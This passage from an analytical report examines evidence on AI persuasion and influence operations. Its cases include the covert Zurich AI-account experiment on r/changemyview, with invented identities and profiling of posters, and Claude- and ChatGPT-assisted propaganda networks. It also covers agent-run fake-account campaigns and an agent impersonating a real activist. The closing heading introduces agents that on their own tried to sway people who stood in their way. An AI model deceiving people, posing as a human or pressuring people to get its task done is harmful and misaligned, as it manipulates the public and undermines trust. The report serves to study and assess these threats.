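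The researchers also choose the rules that determine who sees what. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, one account in five belongs to the propaganda team. If all accounts post equally often, about a fifth of the posts the program randomly picks for an ordinary agent will be propaganda, even if the agent follows none of the propaganda accounts. The agent also receives up to 100 posts every round in a network of just 50 accounts. The simulation therefore gives the propaganda accounts most of the reach that a real botnet would have to gain by getting the attention of busy or bored people.

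Adding more simulated users wouldn't solve this. If the model playing a resident is too easy to persuade, a simulation with a million copies of it will produce the same wrong result, only more precisely. Researchers would first have to show that a simulation reproduces the results of experiments on people, including how quickly the effects fade and how often people act. The belief-cascade researchers say they have not checked their results against data on human persuasion.

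Simulations are more useful for studying the botnet than the public, since language models would also run a real botnet's accounts. They can show whether agents divide up work, copy one another's successful posts or leave patterns that a platform could detect. Schroeder and colleagues recommend using simulated swarms to test detection systems, which doesn't require the simulated public to be realistic.

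### What a test on people would need

A test on people would need to separate the effect of the number of accounts from the effect of their arguments. Researchers could set up private online forums and, in some of them, have one account post five arguments against a wind farm. In others, five accounts would each post one of those arguments, and a control group would see none. If the five accounts changed more minds, the difference would come from the apparent agreement. Researchers could then repeat the test with five accounts that openly belong to one campaign, to measure how much the effect depends on readers thinking the accounts are independent.

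The researchers would have to assign whole forums to each version, because members influence one another, and this would increase the number of people needed. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in opinion, and answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. If people were independent of one another, each version would need about 1,570 people. With 50 people per forum and a modest similarity among members (a correlation of 0.05), each version would need about 5,400 people, or 108 forums. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers.

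Members would also need to be free to ignore the posts, argue with them and leave. The test would have to run for weeks and include some real opponents of the botnet's position. The researchers would record who saw each post, ask members privately for their opinions and offer them a real petition to sign, then ask for their opinions again months later.

Consent is the hardest part, because people who know that a forum contains AI accounts may read it more suspiciously. Researchers could tell members before they join that some accounts may be AI, without saying which ones or what they will argue, and explain everything afterwards. The measured effect might be smaller than on an unsuspecting public. Researchers could give some forums a more prominent warning than others to help estimate the difference.

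## The covert experiment on Reddit

Most of the persuasion experiments so far relied on people who had agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI without consent on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. They ran AI accounts there without telling the members or the volunteer moderators. The researchers remain anonymous and decided not to publish their results, but a draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), is still available.

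On this forum, a member posts a view and others argue against it. If a comment convinces the poster to reconsider or modify that view, the poster replies with a delta (∆), the mathematical symbol for change. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in online arguments, treats the delta as an explicit marker of persuasion and notes that posters usually explain why their view has changed. The Zurich team could therefore use deltas to count how often posters changed their views, without surveying anyone.

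### How the accounts worked

The team started with 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Within two weeks, 21 of them had been shadow-banned, which meant that other members couldn't see what they posted. The remaining 13 carried on, and the moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments. The process for each comment was:

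1. An AI model discarded posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, which the models writing the replies might not have had.
2. A program randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.
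3. The models wrote 16 possible replies, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content.
5. One of the accounts posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The accounts were less independent than an AI agent would be, since people chose the goal and reviewed every comment. They also rarely worked together. The moderators later released an archive of 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so almost no discussion had more than one comment from the accounts. The experiment therefore tested single comments from strangers, not synthetic consensus or long conversations.

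### The results

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

These figures cover 478 posts. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas, when they would have earned 13 at the human rate.

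Personalisation made little difference. A rough calculation puts its benefit over the generic condition between −7 and 10 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate gain, but it gives no reason to expect one. The laboratory experiments also found small gains at most. Training a model on successful comments seems to have made it less persuasive, but the other two conditions also used models from Anthropic and Meta, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the models.

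The researchers also compared the AI with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised comments had a higher success rate than 99% of these members and 98% of the experts among them, who had previously earned at least 30 deltas. The researchers claimed in their draft that AI surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness", but their own figures show that a few members did better.

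### Invented people

Many of the comments came from accounts with invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) measured how common such claims were in the 1,532 released comments. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label each comment and copy out the words that justified the label. They distinguished adopting an identity, where the account claims one for itself ("as a lawyer"), from targeting one, where it refers to the other person's race, politics, age or similar characteristics.

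| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| An identity the account claimed for itself | 42.9% |
| A reference to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Either of these | 67.2% |
| Authority from outside sources, such as studies or laws | 74.8% |
| Authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Authority from formal training or expertise | 3.9% |
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
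| Concession or partial agreement | 72.6% |

The accounts claimed personal experience far more often than qualifications. The same approach would suit a botnet on a town forum, because a neighbour who can't sleep is easier to invent than an acoustic engineer and harder to check.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look. For the identity labels, Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 cases and found no systematic errors. For authority and agreement, they relied on an earlier validation of the same coding scheme. They checked the cognitive bias labels most thoroughly, and two people agreed with the model about 95% of the time. But these people could see the model's labels when they judged them, and Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same 400 examples to improve the model's instructions, so they call the accuracy figures an upper bound. They also describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent,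 although they found it in only 24.4% of comments, fifth among the eight biases they counted.

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts claimed authority much more often than human members do. But they took the human figures from earlier studies of the forum rather than comparing the AI comments with human comments in the same discussions. They also didn't test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas. The archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to, and the Zurich team had no condition in which the accounts were barred from inventing a past. It is therefore unclear whether the lies made the arguments more persuasive.

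### Objections to the result

The draft claims that AI comments changed some people's minds, and that they did so several times as often as human comments did. These two claims need separate tests.

The 17% rate would probably be much lower on the town forum. People who post on r/changemyview have asked to be challenged, and the forum expects them to answer within three hours, so they are likely to read the replies. A resident who supports the wind farm has not asked for a debate and may scroll past. This difference does not explain the AI's lead over human commenters on r/changemyview, because both were addressing the same unusually open-minded people.

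A delta can also mean less than a change of mind. In one example in the draft, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of some subjects awards a delta and thanks the commenter for pointing out factors the poster had ignored, but may still want the higher pay. Deltas are easy to give and publicly visible, and withholding one after a long, polite reply might feel rude. Nobody measured the posters' opinions before and after, or again a month later. So 17% is a poor estimate of lasting changes in belief. Courtesy could explain the AI's lead only if posters were more courteous to the AI accounts than to people. That is possible, since most of the AI comments conceded something, but the extra courtesy would have to account for most of a sixfold difference.

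The missing posts are a more serious problem. By the time of the draft, the accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that later disappeared, leaving 478. People who lose interest and delete their posts are unlikely to have awarded a delta, so excluding those posts probably raises the success rate. In the worst case, where none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the AI's overall rate falls from about 15% to 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate. The researchers don't report whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human rate. If they did, counting those posts would lower that rate too.

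A rough check gives a similar range. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. If these refer to the 13 accounts that stayed active, the accounts earned between 78 and 156 deltas, or about 5% to 9% of 1,700 comments. Some of those comments came from shadow-banned accounts and could not earn deltas.

The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but they had no equivalent group of human commenters. The 2.7% baseline includes every direct reply to a poster, however short, careless or late. The AI comments had a median length of 226 words, were each chosen over 15 alternatives, and usually arrived while the poster was still likely to be online. The AI also skipped posts about recent events, while the human figure may include them.

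Three details support the researchers' finding. They credited a human comment with any delta awarded later in the exchange it started, which makes the human rate higher than a strict count would. They also report that the AI kept its lead after they accounted for how quickly comments appeared, though they don't give the figures. And most of the experts had lower success rates than the AI, despite having taken the forum seriously for years. The AI comments probably did better than the average human comment, but the "six times better" figure compares a carefully selected reply with whatever people happened to write.

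*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) argues that the study had no controls for bots or trolls and may have tested whether language models can persuade other language models. This could cast doubt on whether the effect exists, but only if bots awarded nearly all of the 70 or so deltas, and there is no evidence that they did. AI could also have written some of the comments counted as human, as The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) points out. That would further weaken the comparison between AI and human commenters.

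Finally, no one has peer-reviewed the draft, and outsiders can't repeat its main analysis without knowing which condition each comment belonged to. An error in the data or the counting could have gone unnoticed. However, the deltas were public, so the accounts very likely persuaded someone. There is reasonably good evidence that AI comments changed some views on this forum, and weaker evidence that they were more persuasive than human comments. The evidence is too weak to say how much more persuasive they were, and it doesn't show whether anyone later signed, paid for or voted for anything.

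### The ethical dispute

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and informed the forum's members on 26 April. In their post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they wrote that the forum bans undisclosed AI and that they would have refused permission if asked. They objected to the invented trauma victims and the profiling of posters. They also said that the ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

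The researchers also lied in their instructions to the profiling model. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They argued that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible among about 7,000. Their main argument was that people who know they are in a study may react differently from people who meet a malicious bot without knowing it, so asking for consent would have defeated the purpose.

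The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. That method is much less intrusive, but as Alpert and Adams describe it, OpenAI recruited testers to rate replies, so it didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

Even if secrecy was necessary, the researchers could have instructed the AI not to claim a traumatic past, and they could have left out the profiling. Their results weaken the case for profiling, since the generic comments did almost as well.

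Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Other researchers were also critical, although they disagreed about whether deception is ever acceptable. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that the social value of research can sometimes justify deception, but that researchers should involve the communities they study. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst takes a stricter view of consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She argues that participants are providing a service and that researchers have to tell them about the risks, even when those are low.

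The dispute over harm is partly about whether to consider harm to the forum as well as to individuals. The university initially called the risks minimal and gave trauma, a harm to individuals, as its example. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, was more concerned about the forum as a whole. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the forum can work if they don't. Researchers can't detect this loss of trust by checking each comment for harmful content.

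The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. In a message that a colleague shared with The Atlantic, one of them described receiving dozens of death threats.

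### Testing the claim again

The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies begin. An exact repeat would therefore be difficult at Zurich, and probably at any university that followed the case. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. But they object to manipulating members, so a repeat with their approval would need a different design.

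Researchers could instead get consent for the study but hide who is talking, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their experiments with expert persuaders. Participants still knew they were in a study, which the Zurich team wanted to avoid.

Another approach is to hide the attempt to persuade. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

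The posters on r/changemyview were more like the people in the open conversation, because they had come for an argument. Kalla's result is therefore another reason not to expect a 17% success rate on an ordinary forum. However, the hidden chatbot could argue only after users mentioned the policy, so its effect may have been small partly because it rarely got the chance. A botnet can bring up the wind farm on the town forum at any time, though it can't make anyone read the post.

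## Influence operations observed on real platforms

Governments, companies and political groups have run fake accounts on real platforms for years. Nobody paid people to read the posts, so these influence operations provide evidence about reach, which most experiments can't. They provide much weaker evidence about whether the posts changed opinions, because readers weren't randomly assigned to see them. Humans also set the goals and usually did much of the work, so the operations are only indirect evidence about an AI agent acting alone.

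### Two earlier campaigns

During the 2016 US presidential election, a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior*. They surveyed the same US Twitter users repeatedly and linked each user's answers to the posts that could have appeared in that user's feed. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, most of whom were unlikely to vote for Hillary Clinton anyway, saw far more of the posts than other users did. Users also saw many more posts from news media and politicians than from the Russian accounts.

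A total view count is misleading when exposure is this uneven. Suppose the posts against the wind farm get 10,000 views from the 1,000 residents who use the town forum. If exposure were as uneven as in 2016, ten residents would account for 7,000 of those views, and the other 990 would see about three posts each. Those ten might already be the wind farm's firmest opponents.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. This is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. A study that only compared how two equal groups voted would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces that number, but some elections are decided by less than a point. Exposure also wasn't random, so other differences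 between heavy and light users could have hidden an effect.

The Russian accounts had human writers. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer described fox8, an early network that appeared to use ChatGPT instead. They identified 1,140 Twitter accounts in it, which promoted suspicious websites and replied to and re-shared one another's posts. Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals, which contained the phrase "AI language model". They might never have noticed a botnet that didn't post these refusals. They described how the accounts behaved, but didn't measure whether anyone believed the posts.

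### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often compare influence operations using the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories are based on how far the material spreads beyond the operation's own accounts.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | Fake grassroots posts in Kenya |
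| Two | It appears on several platforms without reaching new communities, or reaches new communities on only one | About 70 fake news sites |
| Three | It appears on several platforms and reaches new communities there | Fake news videos in Bangladesh |
| Four | Traditional media carry it | Radio scripts in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people repeat it or respond to it | A fake research centre in Latin America |
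| Six | It leads to a change in policy, violence or another serious consequence | None of the operations described here |

The scale measures how far a story spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. A false story can reach Category Five because a minister denies it on television, even if nobody believed it. A private message that tricks one person into sending money would stay in Category One, even though it did what the operator wanted.

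### Thousands of articles and few readers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude language models. Anthropic stopped them between December 2025 and August 2026. It put one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. In the remaining case, employees and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to write for outlets that already had an audience.

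One operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 fake news sites. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and found that it supported different political sides depending on who was paying. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement from real people, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two.

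This supports the argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier that producing more false content adds little when people already have more than they can read. Anthropic says it stopped the network early, before it could build an audience. But the operators had created most of the commenting accounts by July 2025, so the network probably had at least four months to find readers. Likes and comments may also understate the readership, because the operators wrote the articles to rank well in search engines, and people who find a story that way may read it without reacting.

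Likes and views can also come from the botnet itself. Anthropic found a platform that a Turkish technology company sold for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. It managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and held voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its records showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, though Anthropic could not verify them. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Such totals do not show how many Malaysians read the posts. Anthropic rated this operation Category Two as well.

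The Kenyan operation was smaller. One person had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, many praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic rated it Category One and concluded that it failed to reach or influence any real people. The company can't be sure of that, because it can't directly observe an operation once the text leaves Claude and has to rely on public sources and other companies.

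A single operator in Bangladesh automated more of the work, using a program that produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in favour of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The stories were for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which was enough to place the operation in Category Three. Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels.

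Anthropic reports that most of the content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement. Earlier figures from OpenAI show that an operation can collect views with little visible effect. One network's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. The network's X account, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers in August 2025 and never got more than four re-shares on a post.

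### Operations that used someone else's audience

Anthropic found that operations reached the widest authentic audiences when state media distributed their material. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui. According to an investigation Anthropic cites, the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group had created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it.

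The station already had listeners when it used Claude to produce more scripts, so an agent without a radio station couldn't get the same reach by writing equally good ones. Anthropic gives no audience figures and doesn't report whether listeners changed their views. Even a state media text could have modest reach. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views.

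The same material can also get different ratings depending on who owns the outlet. Another operation in Anthropic's report used television, satellite radio and shortwave radio, but stayed in Category Two because the network owned the outlets. Radio Lengo Songo also had little independence from the Russian operation, which was rated two categories higher. Pick-up by local news outlets may explain the higher rating, but a difference that large partly reflects the investigators' judgement.

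In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI gave a Russian influence operation its highest rating so far. The operators had set up a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that this was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category Five, and that it did so because the operation had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

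During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the operators spread a fake recording in which an official at the state water company appeared to say that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water supply to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial, according to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper that relayed NBC News' account. Officials thought the recording was worth answering, but their denial doesn't show how many residents believed it or whether anyone acted on it.

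AI played a limited part in this success. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's employees appeared to have produced much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for internal reports (Il Tempo, *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, 2026), but also for forged documents and audio scripts. Some of the reported influence may not have been theirs, since CNA reports that they asked OpenAI's models to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for.

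The International Burke Institute, another Russian front, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, did much worse. It presented itself as a community of experts, but OpenAI (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on its website were copies of work published elsewhere. *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank*, a blog post by the security company Gridinsoft, reports that OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Two cases can't show why one front did better, but the more successful one had real employees doing original research, which would be the hardest part to copy with a botnet.

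The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report allows a more direct comparison because the same operators used both news articles and social media comments. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to edit articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen online outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of these articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, but OpenAI found little evidence that these attracted substantial engagement, as Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the social media activity Category Two, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and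 Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*.

The Iranian operators spread their material further through a dozen outlets that published their articles than through all their comments. The outlets were small to medium in size and specialised in international affairs, so many may have welcomed free articles. Press accounts don't give the number of pitches, so it is unclear how hard the editors were to persuade. Editors were easy to persuade if it took 200 pitches to place 100 articles, but very few were fooled if it took 20,000.

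In the wind farm case, the equivalent would be an article in the local newspaper under an invented name. Residents who ignore the forum might read it, and they might trust it more because an editor chose to print it.

### An agent posing as someone its targets knew

Anthropic also found an operation that used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist. The company linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. The operators copied the activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic could tell, they didn't know the account was AI-assisted. The impersonation accounts also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

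The operators collected about 51,944 messages from these conversations and used them to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Getting people to talk without paying them was one of the main obstacles in the conversation experiments, but here people answered because they thought they knew the sender. On a town forum, an agent that impersonates a real resident starts with the trust that person has earned, whereas an agent with an invented identity would have to spend months earning its neighbours' trust.

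The operation was rated only Category Two on the Breakout Scale, mostly because of how its public material spread. Private messages to a few dozen people will score low on this scale even if they persuade every recipient. Anthropic doesn't report whether the contacts believed the headline, changed their political views or did what the operators wanted. The case does show that an agent using a false identity can get real people to talk to it at length.

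An operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates also targeted both a mass audience and a small one. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview lists testimony delivered at a live session of the council, but Anthropic says in its account of the case that it couldn't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three and said a higher category would require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

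### Campaigns run by AI agents

In most of these operations, people still ran the campaign, with help from Claude or ChatGPT. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 18 September 2026) describes cases closer to an AI botnet. It reports that operators in Iran, China and Israel built agents from Chinese AI models that anyone can download. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, wrote the posts and coordinated their messages. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

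The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, criticised the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026, according to Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). This is a sign of reach, since following an account usually takes a deliberate click. But one person can follow several accounts, some followers may be bots, and a follower doesn't necessarily see or believe every post. An operation may also gain followers by taking over an existing account. OpenAI describes an X account from another operation that had 17,000 followers, but it dated from 2014, had changed its name, and looked to OpenAI as if someone had taken it over.

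In one of the two Israeli campaigns, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave AI agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The agents commented on other people's posts before the Israeli elections and published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Maor Sellek, a co-founder of the company, said this was defensive research into how people could misuse AI, and that the comments had not increased engagement much.

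Sellek denied running an influence campaign, so he had a reason to play down the effect, but his account is consistent with what Meta told reporters. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reports that Meta's automated systems removed most of the accounts. Sellek also said that the model chose the topics and wrote the comments without direct human involvement. The agents therefore had a good deal of freedom, but the company had bought the accounts and given the agents their task.

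The New York Times described the agent-run campaigns as crude, and they may not be typical of current operations. Two Six Technologies (2026), which sells research on online manipulation, found that Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, while the number of accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The company concluded that operators were probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them, and that few were using agents to create accounts. These figures cover only the X accounts that the company could identify, so a successful agent-run network could be missing from them.

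If the conclusion is right, operators who can generate unlimited text for little money have mostly chosen not to post it in bulk on X, perhaps because they learned that extra posts bring few extra readers.

### The 2026 US midterm elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, studied about 274,000 posts about six races in Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan and Ohio. The posts came from 168,000 accounts between 31 August and 19 October. Cyabra estimated that one in nine posts came from inauthentic accounts, but posts by real users still received 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which relays The New York Times' report.

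If both figures described the same posts, fake accounts would have written 11% of them and received 0.2% of the views. The average fake post would then have had about one-sixtieth as many views as the average genuine post. This is only a rough guide, because the one-in-nine estimate covers Facebook, Instagram and TikTok as well as X. The average for genuine posts also includes those by candidates and news organisations with very large followings, so the gap in views per post between fake and real residents would be smaller.

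The share of views could also understate the influence. In the race for governor of Georgia, bots wrote one in four replies to the two candidates' posts. Someone who opens the replies to see what other voters think might get a false impression of agreement, even if few people read any particular reply. Cyabra found no evidence that the networks changed anyone's vote.

Cyabra's figures are estimates from its own software, and the company benefits if people think fake accounts are common. Keith Noble, a vice president at Cyabra, said real people ran some of the accounts while pretending to be someone else's neighbour, so the one-in-nine estimate counts people with false identities as well as AI agents and simpler bots.

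In October 2026, a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516 published two videos with a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the Senate. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that one of them, a fake, had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. The count came from Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats.

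The order of events suggests that bots contributed little to this total. An account with few followers posted the videos, and a network of 15 accounts that a researcher identified as bots immediately shared them. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then spread those posts. At least one of the three had advertised for paid partnerships. KPBS doesn't say how many views the video had before the large accounts posted it, so the bots may have helped bring it to their attention. But an agent that wants this kind of reach may do better to persuade or pay the owner of a popular account than to run a thousand accounts with few followers.

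A view can be a few seconds of a video that plays while someone scrolls past. At the invented rates in the wind farm calculation, 857,000 views would lead about 51 people to act, even if every view came from a different person. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR, "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever." He thinks such operations mainly reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, said the posts just before an election are meant more to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear than to change voters' views. If so, these posts would mainly affect people who already agree with them, as the AI in the petition experiments seemed to do.

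### Campaign chatbots

Several candidates in the midterms openly used AI agents to hold text conversations with voters. Their results show how many people respond when nobody pays them, which the experiments didn't measure, though these agents weren't part of a covert botnet. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that sells the service, said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Ace Parsi, a candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the agent.

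These rates are a little higher than the rate Chen and colleagues got from their Meta advertisements, perhaps because more people notice a text message than an advertisement. The comparison isn't exact, because CBS News doesn't say what Vector counted as a conversation.

At these rates, an agent that texted all 30,000 residents of the town about the wind farm would have 350 to 520 conversations. If those worked as well as the ones in the petition experiments, they would produce about 45 to 100 extra signatures, far short of 500. The real number would probably be lower, because the participants in the experiments had agreed to spend time talking.

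Some voters may talk for a long time, though. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply keep texting for at least an hour. That hour can include long pauses, and Santalucia is describing his own product. But if he is right, several thousand people had long conversations with a political AI without being paid. At least some knew they were talking to a machine. One woman who had been told she was texting a "digital assistant" discussed her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone about it before.

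CBS News doesn't report whether these conversations changed how anyone planned to vote. Vector's agents sometimes try to persuade people and sometimes only ask what they care about, so even with a good record of the conversations, measuring their effect would require a control group. A campaign could easily create one by texting a random half of its list and later surveying both halves.

### Which operations come to light

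Known operations are probably less skilled than average, because investigators find clumsy ones more easily. Suppose there are 100 operations, 90 clumsy and ten skilled, and investigators find 60% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones. They would find 54 clumsy operations and one skilled one, so skilled operations would make up about 2% of known cases but 10% of the real total. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

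AI companies also see only the operations that use their own models, which leaves out the agents in The New York Times' report. Even complete accounts of misuse on Anthropic's and OpenAI's services could omit the most automated botnets.

Anthropic stopped several operations before they had time to build an audience, so their low ratings don't show how far they would have spread. Other operations had already been publishing for months with little response, so there is less reason to think that more time would have helped them.

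Most of the people who supply the figures have an interest in them. Monitoring companies sell protection against botnets, and AI companies want to show that they stop misuse before it does harm. Operators want to impress whoever pays them, and Business Today reports that the operators in OpenAI's October cases inflated their results with misleading calculations. These interests could bias the figures in different directions, so the overall effect is unpredictable.

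Better evidence on whether these operations change opinions would require both repeated surveys of the same people and a record of the posts that could have reached each of them. Eady and colleagues had this data for 2016, but none of the reports on AI-assisted operations in 2026 includes both. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, writes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether those campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

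A botnet could have changed millions of minds without being detected, but this is not very likely. It would have needed a huge audience, and content with a huge audience attracts journalists, fact-checkers and official denials, as the fake recording in Bolivia did, even if nobody traces it to its source. An operation aimed at 30 people would attract much less attention. If it worked, the people it deceived might never find out, and if someone did find out, the operation would rate low on the Breakout Scale.

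## Case reports of agents that tried to sway people

In nearly all the influence operations that companies and journalists have exposed, a person decided to influence public opinion and used AI to do it. A few published cases come closer to an agent deciding on its own to sway people. The agent had a task, such as solving a security puzzle or fixing software, and tried to persuade the people who stood in its way. In other cases, a person told agents to attract money or an audience but left most of the methods to them.

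### The software maintainer who refused

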